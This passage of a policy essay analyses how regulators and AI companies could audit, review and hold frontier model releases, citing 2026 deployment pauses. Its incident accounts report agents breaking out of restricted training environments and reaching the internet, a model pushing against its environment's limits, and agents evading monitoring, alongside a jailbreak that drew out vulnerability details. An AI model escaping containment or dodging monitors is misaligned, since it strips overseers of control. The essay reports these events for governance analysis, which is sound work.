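They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can provide.

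| Level | Duration | What auditors can use | What they could still miss | Feasibility, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one model and a few internal documents | Gaps between the documents and actual practice; any deliberate concealment | Possible now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Staff interviews, incident records, samples of training logs, and models without their safeguards | Problems in areas they didn't sample; long-running concealment | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
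| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to models and decisions, with continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception | Not yet; possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Not yet; possibly late 2027 |

The dates for the two highest levels depend on large investments beginning soon. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

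AAL-1 auditors would have struggled to catch Boeing's failure to share what it knew about MCAS, because they take most of a company's statements at face value. AAL-2 auditors might have found the simulator result in internal documents or heard about it in an interview, but only if they had sampled the right part of the project. Nobody can yet deliver the levels that aim to rule out deliberate deception.

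Speed is a problem at the lower levels too. An AAL-2 audit takes months, so several new models could come out before it ends. It is therefore more useful for judging the company's procedures than for approving a particular model. An AAL-1 audit fits a release schedule better, but a three-week audit would still take up most of the interval between releases.

The cost of audits is modest and likely to be a smaller obstacle than finding enough qualified people to do them. Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000. OpenAI and Anthropic together released a model about every 18 days, or about 20 a year, so auditing every release at that level would cost $6 million to $12 million a year. An AAL-2 audit might cost $1 million or more, and each of the higher levels might cost several million dollars a year.

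### Approving changes in advance

Regulators can also save time by approving a type of change before the company makes it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for medical devices through predetermined change control plans, which Congress authorised in 2022. If the FDA accepts a plan along with the device, the manufacturer can later make the listed changes without a new application. Other changes that would normally need FDA review still need it.

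Under FDA guidance for devices that use AI, a plan has three parts. The manufacturer first describes the specific changes it intends to make. It then sets out a protocol for making and testing them, including the data it will use and the results an update must achieve. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

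Suppose a company sells software that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Its plan might allow it to retrain the software on images from new brands of scanner. The protocol could require that each update be tested on a fresh set of images, detect at least 95% of collapsed lungs, and perform no worse for any group of patients. If an update detected only 93%, the company could not release it under the plan. The company also could not use the plan to add tumour detection, because that would be a new use.

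This approach works best when the product has a narrow purpose and people can agree on the right answer. For example, a radiologist can usually determine whether a lung has collapsed. A general-purpose model may be asked to write code or to discuss a user's depression, so no test set covers all its uses. Retraining it to improve at one task can also change how it behaves in others, so the effects of an update are difficult to list in advance.

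OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update shows how a plan could fail. If a regulator had approved a plan for "personality improvements" in early 2025, with OpenAI's existing tests as the protocol, the harmful April update would probably have passed those tests, as it did in reality, and the plan would have sped up its approval.

Plans could still work for narrower changes. A regulator might allow a company to tighten a safety filter, correct a factual instruction in a system prompt or move a model to different hardware, as long as the weights stay the same and a fixed set of tests shows no loss of safety. The plan could exclude new tools, higher limits on computing effort and any retraining. This would give reviewers more time for new models but do little to speed up those reviews.

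### Choosing who does the review

An AI regulator could delegate to the company itself, to private assessors or to a government institute.

| Reviewer | Speed | Skill | Independence | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Can begin during training | Knows the model and its history best | Weak, because it wants to release the model | Largest, but product work competes for the same staff |
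| Private assessors | Can work quickly if the company gives them access | Strong in particular specialities | Depends on who chooses and pays them | Small pool of experts |
| Government institutes | Depends on their agreements or legal powers | Can use classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks | No stake in sales, but open to political pressure | Depends on budgets and hiring |

The company is the best choice for routine work that others can verify, such as rerunning agreed tests or making a first analysis of an incident. Experience with the Boeing 737 MAX suggests two conditions for delegating this work. Employees who review models for the regulator should have a duty to report safety concerns to it directly, even when nobody asks. A delegation should also end when the company materially changes the part under delegated review, so that the regulator has to decide again with current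 information.

Private assessors have less reason to favour a release, but they currently depend on the companies' goodwill for access, as Axios reported. A tester who publishes a damaging result may worry about being denied access to the next model. A legal right of access would remove much of this pressure. Brundage and colleagues add that when a company refuses access without good reason, auditors should draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors already can.

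Assessors also depend on companies for payment. Brundage and colleagues propose that fees should never depend on the result, that lead auditors should hold no direct stake in the company, and that people who move between auditing and industry should observe a cooling-off period. They also call for progress by the end of 2026 on an alternative to letting companies choose and pay their own auditors.

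Some of these rules are difficult to apply in such a small industry. Other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. An audit firm whose only clients were seven AI companies paying equal fees would get about 14% of its income from each, and losing one client would raise each remaining client's share to about 17%. A firm could reduce its dependence by also working for other industries, or the companies could pay into a common fund that a public body used to hire the auditors. The fund seems better because it also stops companies from choosing a lenient auditor.

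In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, questions whether the US needs a new profession of private assessors. Khan points out that certified private assessors are useful when there are too many reviews for the government to handle. There are roughly five leading developers, and government staff might be able to start sooner than private assessors and would not depend on the companies for fees. Khan accepts that the number of reviews could grow and that using both government staff and private assessors may be reasonable.

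The most suitable candidates for government review jobs often come from the companies they would assess, and the government struggles to match industry pay. Public employment also doesn't guarantee independence. The House committee found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own technical experts in ways that supported Boeing's business interests. A government institute should therefore publish its reasons when its managers reject a technical recommendation, leaving out secret details.

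Government institutes are probably the best choice to review models that could help with weapons or serious cyberattacks, because private firms can't easily use classified information. Private auditors are better suited to reviewing a company's procedures, where they can draw on methods from finance and information security. Both should be able to see the company's own test results and rerun a sample of the tests.

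### When the reviewer runs out of time

OpenAI published a blueprint for federal AI law on June 2, 2026. It would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, evaluate the most capable models before release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release. If it failed to finish by a legal deadline, the company could release the model without penalty.

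Khan objects that this requirement would be weakest when CAISI was busiest. The Erlang loss formula, a standard result from queueing theory, gives a rough estimate of how often models would ship without a full review. Suppose that releases come at random times, each review takes the full 30 days allowed, and each team handles one model at a time. A model that arrives when every team is busy can't get a full review by its deadline, so it ships without one. The table uses the average gaps between releases given earlier, which were 18 days for OpenAI and Anthropic together and 8 days for seven companies.

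| Review teams | Share unreviewed, two companies | Share unreviewed, seven companies |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34% | 60% |
| 4 | 6% | 29% |
| 6 | 0.6% | 10% |
| 8 | under 0.1% | 2% |

With seven companies, fewer than four reviews would be open on average, but four teams would still leave more than a quarter of the models unreviewed because releases come in clusters. A company could also avoid review by deliberately releasing a model during a busy week. Reviewers could do shorter reviews when they were busy, but those might miss rare behaviour.

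The deadline prevents an understaffed agency from delaying a harmless model indefinitely. Khan suggests funding the agency according to its workload, or giving it a limited extension when it runs late. Extra teams would cost little compared with the roughly $100 million a year that Khan says the Great American AI Act implies for CAISI. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released that House bill as a discussion draft in June 2026. Khan expects scarce experts and classified computing facilities to be the main constraints on CAISI at that level of funding.

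OpenAI's blueprint would also require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, and CAISI would certify the organisations that carry out separate technical assessments. Khan warns that very few qualified assessors exist, so Congress could create the duty years before companies could meet it. The blueprint would also override state laws on the same risks, including California's S.B. 53. Khan argues that if this happened before the new assessors were ready, neither the state nor the federal system would work in the meantime.

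Existing rules do less to create a body of assessors. S.B. 53 requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing catastrophic risks, but it doesn't require an outside assessment. The EU's code of practice calls for independent external evaluators, with two main exceptions, which apply if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or if the company has searched and found nobody qualified. Under the second exception, as under OpenAI's proposed deadline, a model can go ahead without an outside review if there is a shortage of reviewers.

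## Slowing deployment when review cannot be shortened

Hiring more reviewers shortens a queue, but some reviews take weeks however many people work on them, and some decisions must be made before anyone uses the model. In either case, the remaining option is to hold the model back until it meets a stated condition. The holds of 2026 lasted from 11 days to about two months, and it isn't always clear what anyone learned from them.

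### Work that has to come before exposure

Studies with human participants take time because effects on people can take weeks to appear. Suppose a company wants to know whether four weeks of daily conversations with a new model make people lonelier. With about 250 people in each of two groups, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation. Recruiting ten times as many people would make the result more precise, but the conversations would still take four weeks. Two weeks for recruitment and one for analysis would bring the total to 49 days, about twice Anthropic's median release interval.

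Most studies of this kind can run after release, because the harm builds slowly and the company can still change the model. A study of whether a model helps untrained people make a biological weapon needs to finish before release, because the result is of little use once the model is public. The company can save time by starting the study on an earlier version of the model, but it then has to show that the result holds for the final version.

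Expert investigation of a new kind of failure is also hard to shorten. Staff can replay a known failure overnight, but they have to understand a new one before they know what to replay. OpenAI published its technical report on the Hugging Face break-in on August 26, the same day Axios published *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The report came 38 days after OpenAI noticed the activity, though some of that time probably went to writing and legal review.

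Rating a new model's capabilities can take almost as long. On August 7, OpenAI decided that GPT-6 Astra might be "Critical" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. A model at this level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems, and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published 25 days later on September 1, confirmed the rating after further tests. The first outside users got Astra two days after that. OpenAI had been tightening its safeguards since August, but outsiders had almost no time to question the rating before the release.

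Deciding to accept a severe risk needn't take long, but someone with the authority to decide has to do so before release. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it said that making any model fully resistant to jailbreaks was probably impossible. Three days later, the US government treated one reported jailbreak as grounds for cutting off access. Anthropic and the government could have argued before the launch about which jailbreaks would justify a withdrawal, but they did so while customers had no access.

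Publishing downloadable weights is the clearest case for waiting, because a developer can end a delay at any time but can never take back the weights. Releasing them in stages doesn't work, since the first person to download the file can copy it for everyone else. Hosting the model for a few weeks first and watching how people use it would reveal ordinary faults, but not what people will do once they have trained the safeguards away. The developer's own staff should therefore remove the safeguards and test the result before publication.

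### Who can order a hold, and what ends it

| Form | Who can order it | What ends it | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed period before release | The company, or a regulator with the legal power to delay a release | The calendar | Anyone an internal copy could harm; users waiting for a fix |
| Staged release | The company, sometimes at a government's request | A decision to widen access | The first users and the people their work affects |
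| Minimum observation time at each stage | The company, or a regulator as a condition of release | Enough use without a noticed failure | Users in the current stage; later users, if nobody notices the failures |
| Freeze on changes | The company | The end of an investigation | Users of the frozen version, which keeps its known faults |
| Withdrawal | The company or a government | A fix, or a government decision to lift its order | People who relied on the model; anyone harmed by copies still in use |
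| Pause in training | In the 2026 cases, only the company | The company's judgement that its safeguards are good enough | Users of models already released |

The 30 days of government access in the US framework are voluntary, so the government can't use them to impose a hold. In June 2026 it used an export control order instead. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order to Anthropic, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier AI.

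Export controls are poorly suited to slowing deployment. The order barred foreign nationals, wherever they were, but not American users. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it had to cut everyone off. In Europe, Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The Commission could begin enforcing those rules in August 2026.

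Freezes are rare, although they would help investigators, who otherwise have to study a model that keeps changing. Beijing Business Today (2026) reported that Anthropic froze the configuration of some training environments after its models attacked real systems during tests. It also reported that Anthropic stopped non-essential training and moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work. The report doesn't cover how long the freeze lasted or what staff learned from it.

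A company can also release a model with some uses blocked. Anthropic released Fable 5 with a very broad filter on biology questions, which blocked many harmless ones, and then spent several weeks rewriting the filter's rules with expert advice. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* estimates that waiting for a better filter would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. Releasing with a broad filter seems a good compromise when the danger is confined to one subject and a filter can recognise it. It would do little about a model that breaks into other systems while working on an unrelated task.

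### The holds of 2026

| Hold | Dates | Who decided | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview limited to selected organisations | From April; Anthropic released a similar model to the public on June 9 | Anthropic | Stronger safeguards for the public model |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 withdrawn | June 12 to July 1 (19 days) | The Commerce Department for foreign nationals; Anthropic for everyone else | A filter that blocks the reported jailbreak |
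| GPT-5.6 limited to selected partners | June 26 to July 9 (13 days) | OpenAI, at the government's request | Not public |
| First OpenAI training pause | Two weeks, announced on August 18 | OpenAI | Better isolation and wider monitoring |
| Second OpenAI training pause | September 20 to October 1 (11 days) | OpenAI | A network gap closed and unknown flaws fixed |
| GPT-6.1 Astra held back | From September 28; GPT-6.2 Astra came out 50 days later | OpenAI | Not public in any detail |

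Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April because of its hacking ability, but let selected organisations use it to secure their own software through Project Glasswing. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding them was less certain. Anthropic used part of the time before releasing Fable 5, a public model of the same class, to prepare safeguards for it. In the month before the release, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on those safeguards by moving staff from other teams.

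Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were withdrawn after a US government order reached Anthropic on June 12. Amazon researchers had gotten Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities, which its safeguards were meant to prevent, and in one case to write code showing how to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic objected that if the government applied the same standard to everyone, no company could release a new frontier model.

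Anthropic and the government then spent about two weeks reviewing the evidence. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, and that blocked requests go to the older Claude Opus 4.8. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding.

The danger may have been small. When Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, all eight produced the same demonstration of the exploit. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but others could easily check it. If the result is right, removing Fable 5 for 19 days did little to stop anyone who wanted to use this technique.

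The order also ended partly through negotiation. Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* describes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly recorded Anthropic's agreement to work with the government on future releases. Anthropic also began drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would rate a jailbreak by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use and how easily people can find it. Anthropic says the Amazon technique would score very low on the first measure. An agreed scale could prevent a similar dispute if the government also accepts the scores.

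The US government's request that OpenAI stagger the release of the GPT-5.6 preview came out of talks with two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, according to Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer". Bloomberg counted 20 partners with access through Amazon's cloud service, according to The Stack's *OpenAI releases our strongest model yet*.

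OpenAI said it would keep testing during the preview, but the results from those 13 days are not public. Responsibility for the wider release is unclear, so OpenAI and the White House could each have blamed the other if a serious fault had appeared later. In Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*, Altman calls the process "very productive", while the White House states that it neither approved nor disapproved the release.

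After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped research runs in which a model could execute code or use tools that reach the internet, then restored them one by one. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a separate two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release, but doesn't give exact dates. When OpenAI published the post on August 18, its largest planned training run was still on hold while staff did smaller runs to see how the model behaved.

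OpenAI used the time to isolate risky work from the internet and to extend its monitoring to all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. It is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something suspicious. If staff can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, they must pause the run. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) also reports this rule, which addresses the mistake staff made on June 27 when they let the test continue.

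**The second pause.** On September 20, an agent in a training run was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap that the new isolation safeguards had left in the filtering of internet addresses and reached a public chatbot. According to Beijing Business Today, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. Detection was much faster than in July, when OpenAI took 11 days to notice its agents' activity.

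OpenAI stopped the affected run and later extended the pause to all training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. Its conditions for resuming, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), were that staff confirm the gap was closed and attack the system again to look for other gaps. Teams of AI agents then tried to break out of their restricted environments and found flaws that OpenAI hadn't known about. OpenAI fixed these and resumed training on October 1, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

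The exercise also found a dangerous flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web uses. Brotli's developers had corrected the error in February without realising that it was a security problem, and hadn't yet released a new version. They have now released one, so the pause protected people with no connection to OpenAI.

These conditions were better than a fixed number of days, but OpenAI alone judged whether it had met them. METR and Redwood Research had separately found ways for agents to avoid OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI reported patching the ones that affected its production safeguards, but Reuters noted that neither organisation had verified this. An outsider could probably rerun a set of escape attempts in a few days, so verification need not lengthen a pause much.

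Customers hardly noticed the pause in training. ChatGPT kept working, and OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol on September 29, two days before training resumed. Pausing training therefore doesn't delay the release of a finished model unless the company separately decides to delay it.

OpenAI delayed its more capable model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour.

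OpenAI trained a model to work for long periods without giving up, and the model then tried to get around the limits of its environment. Only OpenAI staff could use it at the time. *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the company's account of how it paused access, wrote new tests based on what it had seen, strengthened the model and restored access under monitoring. This is a good way to handle a pause because the new tests can also catch the same fault in later models.

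### Setting the length of a hold

A company can decide how long to wait before each expansion of access by working out how much evidence it needs and how long that evidence takes to collect. A fixed wait of thirty days may be far longer than a small change requires, or far too short to reveal a rare fault.

Suppose a company is willing to tolerate *K* dangerous failures a day at the next stage of a release. The next stage will have *g* times as many conversations as the current one, and people notice a share *d* of failures. By the 3/*n* bound, the current stage has to last

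days = 3*g* / (*dK*)

without a noticed failure. The number of users cancels out. A larger stage collects evidence faster, but it also leads to a larger next stage, which needs a lower failure rate.

In the following example, each user has 10 conversations a day, each stage is ten times the size of the one before, and the company tolerates 10 dangerous failures a day. The full release has 10 million users. The company watches the early stages more closely, so people notice a larger share of failures there.

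| Stage | Users | Highest tolerable failure rate at the next stage | Share noticed | Conversations needed without a noticed failure | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 50% | 600,000 | 6 |
| First customers | 100,000 | 1 in 1 million | 30% | 10 million | 10 |
| Wider group | 1 million | 1 in 10 million | 20% | 150 million | 15 |

The three stages take 31 days in total, a week longer than Anthropic's median release interval. If people noticed only 5% of failures at every stage, each stage would take 60 days and the whole release about six months. Paying people to read conversations and follow up on complaints can therefore shorten a release by months.

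Smaller steps also save time. At a noticing rate of 20%, one tenfold step takes 15 days, while four doublings take 12 days and increase use sixteenfold.

Some harms take time to appear. If a wrong dose was not discovered until two weeks after the conversation, each stage would need another 14 days and the total would be 73 days.

A good model can fail this test by bad luck. If a model failed once in 100 million conversations, a tenth of the final limit, there would still be a 28% chance that someone noticed a failure during the three stages. The company should investigate that failure instead of scrapping the model or simply restarting the clock.

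The formula also shows when a staged release can't provide enough evidence. If the harm were so severe that the company would tolerate only one failure every 100 days, the last stage alone would take 15,000 days, or 41 years. The company would have to rely on another argument, such as proof that the model lacks the dangerous ability, or withhold the model.

Early users also need to resemble later ones. If nothing went wrong at any of the 20 partners in the GPT-5.6 preview, and each used the model differently, the 95% upper bound on the share of customers whose setup had a serious fault would still be about 14%. A 13-day preview with 20 carefully chosen partners could reveal a common problem, but it was weak evidence of how the model would behave for everyone else.

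### Delays in Europe

Companies have also held models back from particular countries. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study from the research organisation GovAI, examined 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in the UK, relative to the United States. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% and 15%.

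The study found 68 cases of delay or non-release and tentatively attributed 56 of them mainly to regulation. Data protection law was the main obstacle, especially where it concerned training on personal data, and models that handle images, sound or video seemed to be affected more than text-only models. Nine cases had other main causes, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for a language. These attributions rest on public sources, and a company may blame a regulator for the delay when its product isn't ready.

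Delays rarely affected the best model available. The UK never had to wait for the top model on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The EU waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus while that model ranked first, although European developers could use it through the API from the start.

These figures are at most loosely relevant to arguments about safety holds. They show that legal uncertainty can keep products out of a market, and that the problem eased over time, possibly because regulators explained how the rules applied. They don't establish how long a safety review would take or whether the delays made any model safer. The study found no strong evidence that the EU AI Act had caused delays, but the Act's rules for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the study period and weren't yet enforceable.

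The study found no public release that companies delayed or withheld in either market during the first five months of 2026. It suggests that American national security policy may now be the greater barrier to European access, and the June withdrawal is consistent with that view.

### Objections to slowing down

Holding a release can delay safety improvements, because a new model may be safer than the one it replaces. Claude Opus 5 behaved much better than Claude Mythos 5 in Anthropic's simulated incident, so delaying Opus 5 could have kept some users on a more dangerous model.

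Whether holding back a new model reduces harm depends on how likely the model is to have a serious undetected fault. Suppose the current model causes 10 dangerous failures a day and the new one should cause 5. A 30-day hold would then lead to 150 additional failures. But if the new model had an undetected fault, it might cause 1,000 failures a day for five days before the company withdrew it. If the hold would reveal the fault, it prevents more failures than it adds when the chance of such a fault is above about 3%. A company might reasonably put the chance below that for a slightly retrained version of its current model, but probably not for a much more capable one.

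Regulators can also reduce the downsides of a hold by exempting urgent fixes. A company could then tighten a filter or restore an earlier version during the hold and explain the change afterwards. The exemption shouldn't cover a whole new model just because it contains a fix.

One argument against slowing deployment is that rivals would gain ground. President Trump made a version of this argument after OpenAI's September pause, telling reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China and would stay ahead (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

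Anthropic lost 19 days of sales of its best model because of the June withdrawal, but it kept its technical lead. The strongest model a rival released during those days, according to Epoch AI's list, was GLM-5.2, which scored 152.0 compared with 162.5 for Fable 5.

A company that held every flagship for as long as three months while its rivals did not would probably lose first place. At its recent pace, the top score rises by about 0.7 points in 19 days and 3.5 points in 90, and Fable 5 led the next-best model of the time by only 0.8 points. Long holds are therefore hard to sustain unless they apply to every company.

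Companies also disagree about whether they need to pause. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic argued in August that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. That argument was hard to reconcile with the three break-ins by Claude models that Anthropic had disclosed less than three weeks earlier.

**Agreements between companies raise antitrust questions.** If rivals all delayed their releases, none would fall behind the others. But US antitrust law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint promise to delay products closely resembles an agreement to restrict supply. Customers could reasonably suspect that the companies were protecting their prices.

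The safest way to slow deployment is a public rule that applies to every developer, because companies that obey a law don't need to agree with one another. Without one, each company can set and publish its own conditions for release. Sharing details of a new jailbreak, or agreeing on how to score its severity, is easier to defend than agreeing on release dates, since each company remains free to decide when to launch. None of these options completely removes the legal risk of coordinating, and a company that waits alone still faces rivals that may release first.

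Delaying a model's release does not protect people from harm during the developer's own tests. The Hugging Face break-in came from OpenAI's tests, and it began while the government was still approving GPT-5.6's outside customers one by one.

Holds should also apply to training and internal use. Company policies are only starting to require this. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's released models, but it covers internal use only when a model might get around human oversight. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable, although OpenAI concedes that it can't yet make one as rigorous as those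 in aviation.

A safety case can also be wrong. OpenAI's case for the September training run assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet. Writing down that assumption was still useful because it gave staff a clear reason to stop when the model got online. Boeing's assumption about pilots' reaction times didn't prompt a similar stop, and the FAA grounded the 737 MAX only after a second crash. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release, and requires a review before a model moves between these stages. Each review is a natural point for a hold.

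### Limits on the pace of capability growth

Some proposals would slow the growth of capabilities themselves, so that reviewers have less to catch up with. By August 2026 the leading companies had signed a joint letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, though Axios observed that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping.

On November 30, OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, and that the proposal does not specify the exact threshold or how to pass the check. OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

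Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He offered to collaborate and published Anthropic's figures, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Using it could also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model more capable without improving its text prediction. That would be awkward, since both of OpenAI's 2026 pauses followed incidents with models trained this way.
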